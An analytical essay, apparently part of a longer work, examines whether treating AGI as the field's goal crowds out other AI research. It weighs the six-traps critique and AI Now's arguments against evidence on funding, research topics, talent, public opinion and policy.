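Legislators have mostly avoided making AGI a goal, but developers, investors and universities choose goals too. Critics say that the pursuit of AGI crowds out other goals by drawing money, talent, research attention or policy attention away from them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, makes a detailed version of this case. Its sixteen authors include researchers at Google and Hugging Face. The paper criticizes AGI by name, whereas "How AI Fails Us" had criticized "actually existing AI".

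### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. All six also occur in AI research unrelated to AGI, but they claim that talk of AGI makes the traps worse.

| Trap | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal | Researchers know that "fairness" has incompatible mathematical definitions and argue about them openly, but companies and journalists often write about AGI as if everyone meant the same thing |
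| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make weak experiments weaker | Researchers called it evidence of "imagination" when a model linked objects to their wider visual context, without asking whether people's imagination works like that |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People present a goal as purely technical when it involves political, social or ethical choices | Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's success across environments, but someone has to decide how much each environment counts |
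| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that has too little merit | Companies bet heavily on expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, during the decades when the field neglected deep learning |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions | Engineers can't test a system under standard operating conditions if its maker says it will work in any environment |
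| Normalised exclusion | A field routinely sets its goals without the people affected or experts from other disciplines | Image-recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas, and still did so more than eight years after the problem became known |

The term "generality debt" is modelled on "technical debt", programmers' term for a shortcut that takes more work to fix later. A hospital clerk who pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot is using a product whose maker may never have decided how it should rank job applicants. The hospital then has to decide, probably after someone complains.

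The goal lottery includes chasing top scores on popular tests, which brings researchers money and prestige even if the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, because its publicity gives developers another score to chase.

The examples show that the traps are real, but they are weaker evidence that the goal of AGI makes them worse. The image-recognition software was an ordinary commercial product, and the expert-systems companies sold narrow tools. To test the claim, researchers could compare how often other teams can reproduce results from papers that invoke AGI and from papers on the same subjects that don't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support their argument with other people's studies and don't make this comparison themselves.

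### Whether a better definition would help

The position paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should describe their scientific, engineering and social goals much more specifically. The field should pursue many goals by many routes, and could spread computing power more evenly among them instead of putting most of it into AGI. More communities and disciplines should help choose the goals, including people who use AI systems, label the training data or are affected by the results.

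Someone who wants to keep AGI as the goal could reply that it only needs a better definition. Morris and colleagues proposed one in 2023, with levels of AGI modelled on the levels of driving automation, and they openly discussed what people disagree about. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this helps, and they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They still reject AGI as a goal for two main reasons. People often want it as a goal because it offers a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The words "general" and "intelligence" also raise such high expectations that they will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

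If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and an AGI company could adopt it without changing anything, since OpenAI already describes its mission as benefiting humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly answer this by saying that people know how to check whether a product meets the needs of a particular group, such as patients or scholars. But this replaces the broad goal with specific ones, so their case for specific goals is stronger than their case for this substitute for AGI.

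### "The argument to end all other arguments"

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because people use the prospect of it to override objections to what AI companies are doing now. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about data centre emissions. He argued that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, so the better bet is to build the data centres and let AI solve it. The institute objects that his argument hides the work climate policy requires, such as winning political support and helping people who lose their homes.

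A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows why the argument is so hard to answer. Suppose that a data centre will do $1 billion of damage, and that its supporters value AGI at $1,000 trillion. The project breaks even if it raises the chance of AGI by one in a million:

0.000001 × $1,000 trillion = $1 billion

Nobody can refute the claim, because a change in probability that small can't be measured. If supporters lose the argument about the odds, they can make up for it by assigning AGI a higher value. Opponents can use the same arithmetic by putting an enormous value on avoiding extinction. Either side could still be right, since a technology might be worth a great deal or do terrible harm. But it is reasonable to ask both sides how this particular project would lead to the outcome. AI Now says that people who made earlier promises to fix social problems with technology at least had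 to explain how the technology would do it.

The institute also thinks that AGI gives technical experts authority over subjects they don't know well. It cites a paper in *Nature* reporting that a laboratory run by AI had discovered more than 40 new materials. Two materials chemists then criticised the paper for overlooking systematic errors. The equivalent in a hospital would be to let engineers decide how nurses use AI, on the grounds that general systems will soon replace nursing knowledge anyway. This is a fair warning, although AI Now's description of current models as shallow is out of date now that agents do much software work. As AGI becomes more believable, the argument will persuade more people, and officials will have to take both the benefits and the costs more seriously.

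### What would count as crowding out

Testing whether the AGI goal crowds out other goals means comparing what those goals received with what they would have received if fewer people had pursued AGI. The comparison needs separate evidence for money, research topics, talent and attention.

In a hypothetical example, a country spends $100 million on AI research, of which 20 per cent, or $20 million, goes to alternatives to AGI. The prospect of AGI then attracts new investors, and total spending rises to $300 million. The alternatives' share falls to 10 per cent, but their funding rises to $30 million. If their funding would otherwise have grown to $40 million, the AGI boom has cost them $10 million. If it would have stayed at $20 million, the boom has brought them an extra $10 million. Most of the available evidence is about shares, so it doesn't show which case applies.

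### Money

AI Now argues that companies keep investors paying for ever larger models by continually saying AGI is near, and that this benefits the few firms that already have the data and computing power. This plausibly explains how AGI companies raise money, but it doesn't show that other projects lost funding. An investor who buys shares in an AI company because she expects AGI might otherwise have bought property, and probably wouldn't have paid for a town's consultation platform.

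Research on other goals is short of money. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. About 58 per cent of respondents on ethics and safety named a lack of resources for AI ethics research as a problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that even leading universities have only a fraction of the computing power that companies use. But these fields might have been just as short of money if AGI had never been proposed as a goal.

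The pursuit of AGI could also harm other research by raising the price of what researchers need, even if it takes none of their grants. Suppose a university group has $1 million for computing and pays $2 an hour for each chip, so it can buy 500,000 hours. If demand from AGI companies raises the price to $2.50, the same grant buys 400,000 hours. Large orders could also lower prices by making chips cheaper to produce. Rental prices and researchers' salaries would show which effect was larger, and they are easier to study than investors' intentions.

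Governments could find out how far a shortage of computing power limits research on goals other than AGI by using programmes that already provide it to researchers, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States. If a programme had more good applications than it could support, it could choose among them by lot and later compare what the winners and losers worked on. The comparison would not show whether the pursuit of AGI had caused the shortage.

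The AGI goal is most likely to crowd out other goals where a budget is fixed, as in a university department or a public research agency, and least likely to do so where new investors bring new money. For AI funding as a whole, the evidence so far shows that AGI attracts a great deal of money, but it does not show how much of that money would otherwise have gone to other goals.

### Research topics

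The most direct evidence on whether AI research has narrowed comes from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They collected 1.84 million papers from a large online archive, identified those about AI and used a program to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity in several ways. One of the measures, Rao-Stirling diversity, is

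D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of topics i and j

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two topics' shares of the research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is greater if they seldom appear in the same paper. D is high when research is spread evenly over topics that have little in common.

The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, as researchers applied deep learning to many subjects, and levelled off from 2017. Klinger and colleagues generally found the same pattern with other methods, in some cases with a decline at the end. These results fit a halt in growth better than a collapse.

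The measure has the same weakness as shares of funding. Suppose a field has three topics: image recognition, translation, and the law and ethics of AI. Image recognition and translation are 0.2 apart, and each is 0.9 from law and ethics. If the topics' shares of papers change from 40, 40 and 20 per cent to 48, 48 and 4 per cent, D falls from about 0.18 to about 0.08. But if the field has meanwhile grown from 1,000 papers to 10,000, the number on law and ethics has doubled from 200 to 400. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing field.

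Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than other organisations. They concentrated on language, images, recommendations and the hardware for deep learning, and did less on health, ethics and law. Their papers were also cited more often, with an average of 26 citations for papers involving at least one company and 14 for the rest. Klinger and colleagues' estimates imply that company papers still received about twice as many citations after allowing for the topic, the year and the number of institutions. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including Stanford and MIT, also worked on a narrow range of topics and collaborated closely with companies, although the estimates for individual institutions are very uncertain.

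This evidence doesn't isolate the influence of AGI. A company that studies how to target advertisements has a commercial reason to do so, and would have it even if nobody believed in general intelligence. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and say that it can't establish whether companies caused the narrowing. Their data also end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so they don't describe the field as it is now.

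Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied what researchers said they were trying to achieve. They read the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked every sentence that presented a quality as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers and efficiency in 84 per cent. Only 15 per cent justified how the project met a need in society, and 68 per cent did not mention such a need. Two papers mentioned possible harm, and only one of those discussed it. The readers agreed about individual sentences 87 per cent of the time, but their agreement about which values a paper contained was only moderate.

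Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. They do suggest that authors could succeed without explaining whom their work would help, which supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint about value-neutrality. But half the sampling years came before deep learning took over, when few companies were publicly pursuing AGI, so this omission is unlikely to have started with the present enthusiasm for AGI. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of study to other branches of computer science. It leaves for later the question that matters most here, which is whether the values are associated with particular sources of funding.

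The AGI goal could still influence research by changing how researchers interpret failure. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that researchers who regard intelligence as one universal capacity tend to treat a model's mistakes as engineering problems that more data or a larger model will solve. Those who regard it as many capacities are more likely to conclude that the method doesn't suit the task. If a translation model fails on legal documents, the first group would train a larger model, while the second might build one for lawyers. A goal could plausibly change what people study in this way, but Oldenburg and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

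### Talent

Crowding out is more plausible for talent than for money, at least until universities have trained more people, because a researcher can't work full-time on two projects. Companies already employed many of the leading researchers before the recent boom. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson noted that companies hired almost 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020.

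In Klinger and colleagues' larger collection, by contrast, the 15 most active companies took part in almost 60 per cent of AI papers in the mid-2000s, when there were few, but in only about a quarter between 2015 and 2019. Their share then fell further because other researchers published so much more. So companies increased their share of the most influential papers while the field outside them grew quickly. Many of the people the companies hired worked on search, advertising or speech recognition, and can't be counted as lost to AGI work.

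Most researchers also don't say that AGI should come first. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the AAAI report found that 77 per cent prioritised designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 per cent prioritised pursuing AGI directly. The survey had 475 respondents, 67 per cent of them from universities and 53 per cent from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Respondents could choose which themes to answer, and only 31 per cent, or about 147 people, answered the questions on AI in robots and other physical bodies, so the result on AGI may also rest on far fewer than 475 people.

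A researcher could agree with both options, wanting to build AGI while insisting on an acceptable level of risk. Still, the answers are evidence against the idea that the whole field believes in pursuing AGI. People who don't share that goal may still work towards it because that is where the jobs and computers are. One respondent complained, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs". A survey of opinions can't show how many people work towards a goal they don't share.

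Klinger and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to follow researchers who move from universities to companies and see whether their topics change. To test for an effect of the AGI goal, the study would have to compare people who joined AGI companies with similar people who joined other technology firms and others who stayed at universities. If those at AGI companies gave up work on health or education far more often than the other two groups, that would be good evidence of crowding out. The existing figures show that companies attract many researchers, but not what those researchers would have done elsewhere.

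### Public concern

Researchers have experimentally tested only part of the crowding-out charge, the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival, such as AI escaping human control. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about catastrophe, another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all three measures.

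The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (P = 0.051). In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. But participants in that experiment rated every statement instead of one of each type, so it was not an exact repeat, and the earlier result is worth testing again. In every group, people considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

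Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, take a similar view. They argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the warnings draw little public attention away from other issues.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as a refutation of the distraction charge. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Even if people rate both dangers highly, an editor still has to choose which one leads the front page. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage. Warning about extinction is also different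 from trying to build AGI, and Aguirre, for example, opposes building it because of that danger. The experiments are good evidence against a simple form of distraction among the public, but they provide little evidence about laboratories or legislatures.

### Policy attention

Survey respondents can be concerned about several risks at once, but officials have limited time to divide among them. In 2023, before the British government's summit on AI safety, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with present risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies assess risk, discusses their editorial as an example of criticism that seeks to push existential risk aside. AI Now thinks that talk of an AI doomsday has reduced the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, leaving little room for questions about who controls it or what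 it is for.

Some evidence suggests that legislators can consider AGI alongside other subjects. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee responsible still discussed catastrophic risks and said they could not be ruled out. *WHO and artificial intelligence* cites earlier research that found a mixture of "strong" narratives, which describe AI as human-like or superintelligent, and "weak" ones about specific applications in policy documents. By contrast, the research found that strong narratives dominated academic and public debate.

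The EU added rules for general-purpose models without dropping its rules for specific uses of AI, such as hiring. It later postponed the rules for specific uses, mainly because the technical standards were unfinished. The delay would suggest that work on general-purpose models had crowded out other work if officials had moved staff from the hiring rules to the general-purpose rules and the standards had then fallen behind.

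Researchers could look for crowding out by tracking the subjects of committee hearings, the work regulators assign to staff and the bills that stall. They could then check whether work on present harms drops after a major AGI announcement, such as the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and compare any drop with changes in work on unrelated subjects over the same weeks. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think that crowding out is possible in a small, overworked regulator, but too strong to say that AGI has taken over AI policy.

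### The case for one ambitious goal

Defenders of the AGI goal can argue that it also helps the alternatives. An ambitious goal attracts investors and young researchers who would not have joined a programme to improve benefits software. The general models they produce become components for other people's projects, including tools for public deliberation. Drexler's bounded services and Acemoglu's assistants for mechanics would also be cheaper to build on an existing model than from scratch. Klinger and colleagues found that diversity rose for five years after 2012, as one general method spread into many subjects, and then stopped growing. The rise gives this argument some support.

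An ambitious goal does not always repay what people spend on it. In the 1980s the US government put about $1 billion into the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at broad advances in AI for military and commercial use. AI Now describes the initiative as a failure even by the programme's own standards. Its grand goal did attract money, but the government could have spent that money on other research. Private investors' money is harder to redirect, so the argument that a grand goal brings in new resources is stronger for private investment.

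Progress on general methods also may not need AGI as its goal. Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games, and deep learning researchers later found that the chips suited their work. Backpropagation, the method for adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, was of little practical use for decades until computers became fast enough. These examples show that useful general tools can come from narrow commercial aims, or from researchers who persist with an unpopular idea. They don't show that the latest models, which cost far more to train, would have been developed without the goal of AGI.

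General models also suit some alternatives better than others. Klinger and colleagues point out that deep learning works best where data are plentiful, as in advertising, and less well in fields with fewer data, such as education. Doctors also need to know why a system recommends a treatment, and they may not be able to find out from a large model. Someone building for a school or a clinic may therefore gain little from a new general model and still lose a colleague to the company that made it. A fair test would compare the money, staff and practical success of similar projects before and after general models appeared, including some projects that can easily use the models and some that can't.

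But the case for funding alternatives doesn't depend on whether AGI has taken money from them. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Acemoglu in which researchers crowd into the leading technology even when society would be better off if some of them kept working on another. Everyone benefits from having a second method, so no single researcher or company has enough reason to pay for it. A public funder could correct that, but it would have to choose among methods that look unpromising, with advice from researchers who each want the grant. Most public research budgets are also much smaller than those of the largest companies, so Klinger and colleagues think grants would have little effect unless regulation also gave companies a reason to change what they build.
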